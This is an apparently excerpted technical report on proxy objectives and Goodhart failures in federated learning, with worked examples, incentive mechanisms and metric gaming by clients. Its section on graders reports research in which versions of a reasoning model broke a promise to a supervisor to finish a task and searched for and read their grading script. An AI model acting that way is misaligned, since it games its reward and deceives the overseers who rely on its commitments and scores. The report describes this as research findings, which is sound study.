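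The bound of Wang and colleagues multiplies two quantities. One measures how far the weights in F̃ are from the intended weights:

χ² = (p_1 − w_1)²/w_1 + … + (p_m − w_m)²/w_m

The other, κ², measures how much the clients differ. Where the gradient of F̃ is zero, κ² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the clients' gradients, using the weights w_i. At such a point, the gradient of the intended objective satisfies:

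‖∇F(x)‖² ≤ χ²κ²

In Example A, the weights are ½ and ½ in F and ¼ and ¾ in F̃, so χ² is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. At 75, the clients' gradients are 75 and −25, and the average of their squares, using F̃'s weights, is 1,875. The bound is therefore 1/3 × 1,875 = 625. The gradient of F at 75 is 25, and its square is also 625, so the bound is exact here.

The theorem for a whole training run allows twice as much, 2χ²κ², plus a term that vanishes with more rounds and smaller steps. Wang and colleagues use a two-client example like this one to show that the lasting term is real and not a product of their proof. (In that example they print χ² at twice its correct value and κ² at half, and the errors cancel.)

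With two clients of this kind the bound is always exact, but with more it can be far too high. Suppose three clients with equal intended weights have minima at 0, 0 and 100 and take one, three and two steps respectively. The unequal step counts only move weight between the two clients with minima at 0, so F and F̃ are both lowest at 33.3. The bound still allows a squared gradient of 494.

The excess loss depends on the curvature as well as the gradient. In Example A, where the curvature is 1 and the gradient is 25, the excess loss is half the squared gradient, or 312.5. If the curvature were 0.01, the same gradient would mean an excess loss of 31,250.

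### What "arbitrarily different" means

Giving client 2 in Example A more steps increases χ² without limit, but the loss levels off:

| Client 2's steps | Minimum of F̃ | χ² | κ² at these weights | χ²κ² | F above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 0.33 | 1,875 | 625 | 312.5 |
| 9 | 90 | 1.78 | 900 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 99 | 99 | 24.25 | 99 | 2,401 | 1,200.5 |

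The loss can't exceed 1,250, because the model can't go beyond client 2's minimum at 100. The published theorem doesn't account for this limit. It requires a single κ² that works for every set of weights, and in this example that κ² is 2,500. With 99 steps, the theorem therefore allows a squared gradient of about 121,000, roughly 50 times the true value.

The excess loss can therefore become arbitrarily large for these two clients only if their minima also move apart. Moving client 2's minimum from 100 to 1,000 raises the excess loss from 312.5 to 31,250. But the lowest possible value of F also rises a hundredfold, to 125,000, so F still ends up 25% above that value.

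A short calculation gives a limit on this ratio for any set of clients whose losses are never negative, provided that the steps are small and training finds the lowest point of F̃. Up to a constant factor, F̃ is F with each client's term multiplied by its step count. The multipliers all lie between the smallest count, K_min, and the largest, K_max, so minimising F̃ gives:

F(x̃) ≤ (K_max / K_min) × F(x*)

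In Example A, this limit allows F to be three times its minimum, but F is actually 1.25 times its minimum. In the CIFAR-10 test by Wang and colleagues, where clients took between 16 and 408 steps, the limit would be 25.5 times. That is too loose to be reassuring, but it doesn't depend on how much the clients disagree. It also implies that if one model fits every client perfectly, unequal step counts do not increase F at the minimum.

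### Proxies that leave something out

Much worse results are possible when a proxy omits something of value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person whose utility U increases with each of several attributes of the world. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also increases with every attribute. An AI system receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it increases this proxy as far as the resources allow.

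They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The service starts with levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, which add up to a utility of 16. Shifting resources towards the first two attributes raises utility to 20 when all four levels are 5. Continuing until diversity and well-being reach 0 lowers it to 14.1.

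A second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. For any utility level u, the states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, states far enough away in any direction must be infeasible or have utility below u. If some omitted attribute can also fall low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below.

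In an example from Neth, happiness x and beauty y matter equally, so utility is x + y. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32. The proxy includes only happiness.

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness when the proxy is highest | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Neth's version has a lowest level of 0, and this report adds the other two rows. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, but an optimiser that ignores beauty will give up any amount of beauty to gain the last few hundredths of happiness.

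### Neth's alternative conditions

Neth considers compactness too weak in one respect, because it shows only that optimising the proxy would be harmful if an omitted attribute could fall far enough, and perhaps it can't. For example, someone who starts with happiness and beauty both at 2 has a utility of 4. If the lowest level is 0, maximising the proxy raises that utility to 4.25, even though the condition holds.

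It is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a floor. There may be a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still do harm above that limit. Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best state.
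- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its lowest level at the start, and every feasible state in which it is at that level is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

In the example, Actual Balance holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, where utility is 6, but not if they both start at 2. These conditions imply less about the size of the harm than the unlimited-harm theorem does, but they are easier to defend because they require only that the omitted attributes matter enough.

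Neth also distinguishes two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss compares the outcome with the best feasible state, and actual proxy loss compares it with the starting state. In Example A, FedAvg's ideal loss is 312.5 wherever the run starts. Its actual loss is 262.5 for a run that starts at 60 and −937.5 for one that starts at 0, so the second run is worth doing despite its wrong target. Neth suggests finding and maximising the true objective whenever the effort this takes is smaller than the ideal loss. With unequal step counts, FedNova's division takes almost no computation, so even a small ideal loss justifies it.

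### When a client is missing

Besides proxies with the wrong weights or missing features, Neth describes proxies that share no features with the goal and are only correlated with it. A company that trains a keyboard on its employees' phones and then sells it to the public is using this last kind of proxy.

If client 1 never takes part in Example A, F̃ has a missing feature and w_1 is zero. χ² divides by w_1, so it is infinite, and Wang and colleagues' bound no longer limits anything. But the model only moves to 100, where F is 2,500, twice its minimum.

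Most premises of the unlimited-harm theorem hold in this case if we treat each client's negated loss as an attribute. The intended utility increases with both attributes, the proxy includes only client 2's, and client 1's loss has no upper limit. The compactness condition holds too, because F becomes very large for models far from 50.

The premise about resources is the one that fails, because at 100, making the model even worse for client 1 would not help client 2.

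Some common losses never reach their minimum, and then this premise can hold. Suppose two clients have identical examples, but client 1 labels all of them 0 and client 2 labels all of them 1. The model can only give every example the same probability q of label 1. With cross-entropy, client 1's loss is −ln(1 − q) and client 2's is −ln q. Write s_1 and s_2 for these losses with a minus sign. Then:

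e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) = (1 − q) + q = 1

This has the same form as Neth's constraint on happiness and beauty. If client 1 never takes part, training moves q towards 1. Client 2 gains less and less, and client 1's loss grows without limit.

Client 1's loss grows slowly, however. If the model has one parameter x, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and training starts at q = ½ with steps of size 1, the loss takes about a million steps to rise from 0.69 to 13.8. But the model gets all of client 1's examples wrong after the first step, so its accuracy on them can't fall any further. Giving client 1 even a small weight keeps its loss bounded. With a weight of 0.01, q levels off at 0.99 and client 1's loss at 4.6.

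Missing clients may also suffer because nobody trains the model on what they need. If the only people who type in Welsh never take part, the parameters that matter only for Welsh words stay roughly where they started. Predictions for Welsh remain poor, but training doesn't make them worse, whereas it would in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a changing proxy can lead to the best state. At each stage, the person selects the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit of resources, and the system trades between these two while holding the others fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't do that. The objection is weaker for clients that take part, since they can report their losses and the server can adjust their weights, but it applies in full to missing clients.

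### Losses that help nobody

Changing the weights redistributes losses between clients. Suppose the two hospitals with 900 and 100 records have losses of ½x² and ½(x − 100)². When FedAvg changes their weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.988 and 0.012, x moves from 10 to 1.2 and F rises by about 9%. The smaller hospital's loss rises from 4,050 to 4,879, and the larger hospital's falls from 50 to 0.7.

This kind of exchange always occurs if every client has a positive weight and training finds the global minimum of F̃. A model that was better for one client and no worse for any other would have a lower F̃, so the trained model is not Pareto-dominated.

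Client drift can produce a dominated model. In the two-parameter version of Example B, client 1 has its minimum at (0, 0), with curvature 1 in x and 10 in y. Client 2 has its minimum at (100, 100), with curvature 10 in x and 1 in y. The step size is again 0.05.

| Local steps | Final model | Loss for each client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (90.9, 9.1) | 4,545 |
| 2 | (88.5, 11.5) | 4,577 |
| 5 | (81.1, 18.9) | 5,078 |
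| 10 | (71.3, 28.7) | 6,651 |
| Unlimited | (50, 50) | 13,750 |

Client 1's loss gives y ten times as much weight as x, and client 2's loss does the reverse. The intended minimum therefore has x near the value that minimises client 2's loss and y near the value that minimises client 1's. As the number of local steps increases, the average reflects these weights less. From the model with ten local steps, raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1 would reduce both clients' losses by about 210.

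This outcome is worse for both clients than the intended minimum, so a designer can't defend it by saying that one client deserved more weight. Saving communication could still be a defence, particularly with two local steps, which raise each client's loss by only 0.7%.

The waste can be arbitrarily large. If the larger curvature is c instead of 10, unlimited local steps multiply each client's loss by (1 + c)²/(4c), which is about 3 when c is 10 and 25.5 when c is 100. The lasting term in Wang and colleagues' bound includes none of this waste, because equal step counts make χ² zero. Their analysis places drift in the part of the error that disappears as steps get smaller.

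### Catastrophic Goodhart

In language models, rare, extreme errors in a reward model can produce unlimited proxy gains. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. They prove that the usual penalty on KL divergence can fail as a safeguard if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution.

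For example, suppose the original model produces an answer with an error above t with probability 1/t². A new model is the same, except that it produces such answers with probability 100/t. This raises the average error by about 100 or more, whatever t is. If t is a million, only one answer in 10,000 is affected and the KL divergence is about 0.002. If t is a billion, the divergence is about 0.000002. The proxy reward rises by the same amount as the average error with almost no KL penalty, while the average true value barely changes. If the original probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 100.

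"Catastrophic" here means that the optimised model ends up no better than the original. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* constructs a worse case, in which large errors tend to occur with low true values, so selecting for the proxy drives the true value to its minimum. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

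They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found the scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. If the highest-scoring input found for the larger model made up 1% of answers, the average reward would rise by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of about 13. A wider search might find more extreme scores, but the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, not that training produces them. Developers can also rule out this kind of collapse by using a reward with an upper limit.

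### What a collapse would look like in federated training

When every client takes part, no similar collapse happens at the minimum of F̃. F̃ includes each client's loss, so a model that is extremely bad for one client also has a high value of F̃. Such a collapse would require a missing client whose loss can keep rising while the others' keep falling, as in the example with opposite labels.

Heavy tails in the updates themselves can also do sudden damage, because the server averages whatever the clients send and one enormous update can ruin the shared model. Yang, Qiu and Liu (2022), in *Taming Fat-Tailed ("Heavier-Tailed" with Potentially Infinite Variance) Noise in Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with five of ten clients taking part in each round. In one run, accuracy dropped suddenly as the size of the updates spiked. They also estimated the tail index of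 the noise in the updates, where a value below 2 implies infinite variance. It was below 1.15 in every setting they tried, and lower when the clients' data differed more.

*Efficient Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2024) proves that, for strongly convex objectives, the variance of the global loss can become infinite after one round if even one client with heavy-tailed gradients has any chance of taking part. Real gradients are finite, but Yang and colleagues note that they can still be large enough to destroy a model.

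Steps that are too large can cause a collapse even without noise. In Example B, client 2's loss has curvature 10, so with a step size of 0.25, each step overshoots the minimum and lands 1.5 times as far from it. After ten steps, the client is 58 times as far from its minimum as when it started.

In both cases F and F̃ get worse together. In catastrophic Goodhart the proxy reward keeps rising, so developers who watch only the proxy would think training is going well. A federated collapse is much easier to notice and is better described as unstable training than as a proxy failure.

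Yang and colleagues prevent it by clipping, or shrinking any update that exceeds a set size. However, clipping can itself shift the point where training settles. Suppose three clients with equal weights have losses of curvature 1, with minima at 0, 0 and 150, so that F is lowest at 50. Each client takes one step of size 0.1, and the server limits every update to a size of 5. At 50, the unclipped updates are −5, −5 and +10, which cancel. Clipping reduces the last one to +5, so the model moves down and settles at 25.

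## Whether anyone exploits the gap

The cobra breeders made money because the authorities paid for something different from what they wanted. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes adversarial failures of this kind as involving an opponent that tries to exploit a victim. The victim doesn't or can't cause the failure alone.

If every client follows the protocol, federated training has no such opponent. In Example A, client 2 takes three steps because of its data or its processor. Minimising F̃, like minimising any proxy, favours models that the proxy overrates, but training would follow the same path to 75 whatever F was.

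One test for exploitation is to change the rule and see whether behaviour changes. If the server switched from FedAvg to FedNova, an honest client 2 would still take three steps, whereas Goodhart's banks responded to the new rules.

### Models that respond to their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this sort on language models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

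To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour and another party, such as the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Describing only one party's preference had not worked, because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

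They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's influence on coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotes, also grew during training. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and uncertain on the other two.

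In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said its models were unlikely to manipulate their proxy because the models weren't powerful enough, and warned that its curves might not hold for models that could. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some versions of o3 searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of runs.

FedAvg's gap doesn't depend on anyone exploiting it. A large language model trained by FedAvg might contain information about how the server weights clients, but no local step would reinforce using that information, since each step depends only on one client's loss.

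### Extra steps as a strategy

The clients' owners can respond to the rule even if the model can't. In Example A, client 2's owner can cut that client's loss by three quarters by choosing three steps instead of one, but this raises client 1's loss. If client 1's owner also chose three steps, the model would return to 50, and both clients would do three times the work for the same result.

When the curvatures differ, such a race also makes the model worse. The table uses the two-parameter version of Example B, where each client's loss is steep in one direction and flat in the other, with a step size of 0.05. Each cell gives client 1's loss and then client 2's, both calculated by hand.

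| | Client 2 takes one step | Client 2 takes two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 takes one step | 4,545 and 4,545 | 5,726 and 3,697 |
| Client 1 takes two steps | 3,697 and 5,726 | 4,577 and 4,577 |

A second step lowers a client's own loss whatever the other client does. If both owners add one, both end up worse off than if neither had. Each then has the same reason to add a third. If computation were free, they would keep adding steps, and each client's loss would approach 13,750, its value with unlimited steps.

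Owners might also take extra steps because someone pays them to. In *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling* (2025), the server announces a reward factor γ and each client then chooses its number of local steps. The reward grows in proportion to the steps, the cost grows with their square, and the best choice is:

K_i = γ(1 − d_i) / (2c_i)

Here c_i is the client's computing cost and d_i is the relative distance between its model and the shared one. If two clients have the same d_i but one has a third of the other's cost, the client with the lower cost takes three times as many steps. Under plain averaging with small steps, these payments would recreate Example A, even if neither owner cared where the model ended up.

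### False reports

FedNova's division by the number of steps removes most of the advantage of taking more of them, but only if clients report their counts honestly. A client that takes three steps and reports one keeps its advantage. It could also take one step and multiply the result by three. Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, show that if client k multiplies everything it sends by γ and the others are honest, training minimises:

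p_1F_1(x) + … + γp_kF_k(x) + … + p_mF_m(x)

This is the same surrogate that unequal work produces when steps are small, with γ in place of the extra steps. Tripling client 2's updates therefore also moves the minimum in Example A to 75. Secure aggregation makes such scaling hard to detect because it hides individual updates.

A client can gain from this without being a rival of the others. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) assume that clients want only an accurate model for their own data. In their example, four clients have quadratic losses, and the average loss is lowest at x = 1.25. The first client, whose loss is x², triples its gradients and moves the model to about 0.94. This lowers its own loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third client's from 3.69 to 5.39. Each client sends one gradient per round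 in this protocol, so there would be no gap between F̃ and F if all clients were honest.

Exaggeration has a downside for clients with little data, because it reduces the help they get from other clients' data. Zhang and colleagues simulated a client with 50 examples training alongside one with 400. The smaller client did best with a γ only slightly above 1 when the two had similar data, and with an infinite γ, which amounts to training alone, when their data differed greatly. Clients therefore have the most to gain from exaggerating when they have enough data and it is unlike the other clients' data.

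A false dataset size instead changes the written objective. *Federated Learning* (2021), an overview from a signal-processing perspective, points out that a client can change FedAvg's averaging weights by reporting a false number of examples. Suppose both clients in Example A hold 1,000 records, the designers want every record to count equally, and client 2 claims to have 3,000. The server's written objective then has weights of ¼ and ¾ and is lowest at 75, and FedNova with small steps takes the model there. The surrogate equals this written objective, so the check for a displaced minimum detects no problem, since the average of the clients' gradients under the server's weights is zero at 75.

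The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law fully applies here, and the case fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which was hard to apply to honest clients. The designers use reported records to measure how much data a client contributes. This measure works while nobody has a reason to misreport, but it can fail once owners realise that it determines their influence.

Paying clients for their data can make this worse. According to *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), if rewards depend on what clients say about their data or accuracy, a self-interested client does best by reporting the best possible result and skipping the work of training. Secure hardware that verifies the work might help, but it may be impractical on phones.

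Clients can also change the weights without lying. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) lets each client choose how much data to contribute by weighing the benefit against drawbacks such as loss of privacy. The weights then come from a Nash equilibrium, where no client can do better by changing only its own choice. If one hospital uses all of its 1,000 records and another uses only 333 of its 1,000, the weights are about ¾ and ¼. Maleki and colleagues take the objective with these weights as the one to minimise, so for them there is no gap, but there would be one for a designer who wanted all 2,000 records to count equally.

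### Making honesty worthwhile

Economists have a standard way to discourage exaggeration, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each participant for the harm its presence does to the others. Zhang and colleagues adapt it to federated learning. Client k pays:

(1/p_k) × [the others' weighted loss at the final model − the lowest weighted loss they could have had without client k]

In Example A, client 1 would have a loss of zero without client 2. If client 2 is honest, the model settles at 50, where client 2 pays 1,250 and has a loss of 1,250, for a total of 2,500. If client 2 triples its updates, its loss falls to 312.5 but its payment rises to 2,812.5, for a total of 3,125. Its total is lowest when the model settles at 50, so it has no reason to exaggerate. This assumes that its owner values a unit of loss as much as a unit of money. The server also has to do further training to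 find out where the model would have settled without each client.

The payment doesn't prevent clients from lying about how much data they have if the weights depend on reported records. If client 2 claims 3,000 records, the model settles at 75 and client 2 pays only 937.5, because its own weight is larger and client 1's is smaller. Its total is then 1,250, half of what it would be if it reported honestly. Zhang and colleagues give clients equal weights in their main theorems, which removes this opportunity, but a designer who wants every record to count equally can't use equal client weights.

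Chakarov and colleagues propose payments between clients, so the server neither gains nor loses money. They prove that, with these payments, honesty is close to the best strategy for each client if the others are honest. In their experiments on handwriting, tweets and lines from Shakespeare, the payments removed the incentive to exaggerate, including under FedAvg.

Payments may not deter someone who only wants to damage the model. Servers can limit this harm by taking the median of the updates instead of the mean, so that a few extreme updates have little effect. But honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates. If three honest clients' losses have equal curvature and minima at 0, 0 and 150, F is lowest at 50, but the median takes the model to 0.

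### Measuring gaming and its cost

Kim and colleagues offer a general framework for these problems. They separate welfare, meaning how well the model serves the people it is for, from the metric the server observes and rewards. A client games the metric if it changes its behaviour in a way that raises the metric without raising welfare.

Their manipulability index measures how much room a system leaves for this. It is the largest value, over all the changes that any one client could make, of:

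rise in the metric / (rise in welfare + ε)

A fall counts as zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.01, a change that raises the metric by 0.05 and welfare by 0.04 scores 1, while one that raises the metric by 0.05 and lowers welfare scores 5. With an ε of 0.001, the second score would be 50, so the index depends heavily on an arbitrary constant whenever gaming is possible. It also ignores how far welfare falls. A second index, the price of gaming, covers that:

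(welfare without gaming − welfare with gaming) / welfare without gaming

Kim and colleagues then ask how severe penalties should be. A client's payoff is its earnings minus α times its expected rate of detected violations, where α is the strength of the penalty. Gaming stops being worthwhile once α exceeds the extra earnings divided by the increase in the detection rate. For example, if gaming earns 10 more than honest work and auditors flag it in 30% of rounds instead of 5%, α must be above 10/0.25 = 40. If auditors flag gaming and honest work equally often, no penalty can deter gaming.

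Penalties can also deter useful cooperation, such as sharing information about calibration, if auditors sometimes mistake it for gaming. Kim and colleagues state that the penalty at which all useful cooperation stops is never lower than the penalty that stops gaming, but their assumptions don't guarantee this. If the only useful form of cooperation earns 1 extra and raises the rate of flags by 50 percentage points, it stops at an α of 2, while gaming stops only at 40. There may therefore be no penalty that prevents gaming and preserves cooperation.

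In the simulation, making 30% of clients game the metric reduced welfare from 0.952 to 0.325, a price of gaming of about 66%. The metric also fell, from 0.952 to 0.358, so an operator with a record of earlier rounds would almost certainly notice, although the paper describes the metric as still looking healthy. Raising the penalty from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the price of gaming only from 66.8% to 64.3%. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because the gaming clients had fixed strategies and could not decide to stop.

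Kim and colleagues also tested hidden evaluation in the simulation. When they reduced the weight of public tests from 100% to 20%, the metric became more accurate, with its difference from welfare shrinking from 0.058 to 0.011, but welfare fell from 0.341 to 0.309.

Their experiment with real training is a clearer case of hidden damage. Thirty clients trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The public score covered only the first five classes, and welfare was accuracy on the other five. In one condition, 30% of the clients discarded their examples of the last five classes and trained to do well on the public test.

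| | No gaming | 30% of clients gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Public score, first five classes | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy on all classes | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Welfare, last five classes | 89.8% | 86.2% |

The price of gaming here was 4%. An operator who saw only the first two rows, or a designer who cared about overall accuracy, would conclude that the model had improved. The result counts as harm because Kim and colleagues defined welfare as accuracy on the last five classes. In a related experiment, gaming reduced welfare by 5.2 percentage points when the public score ignored those classes and by 2.9 points when they made up 60% of the score.
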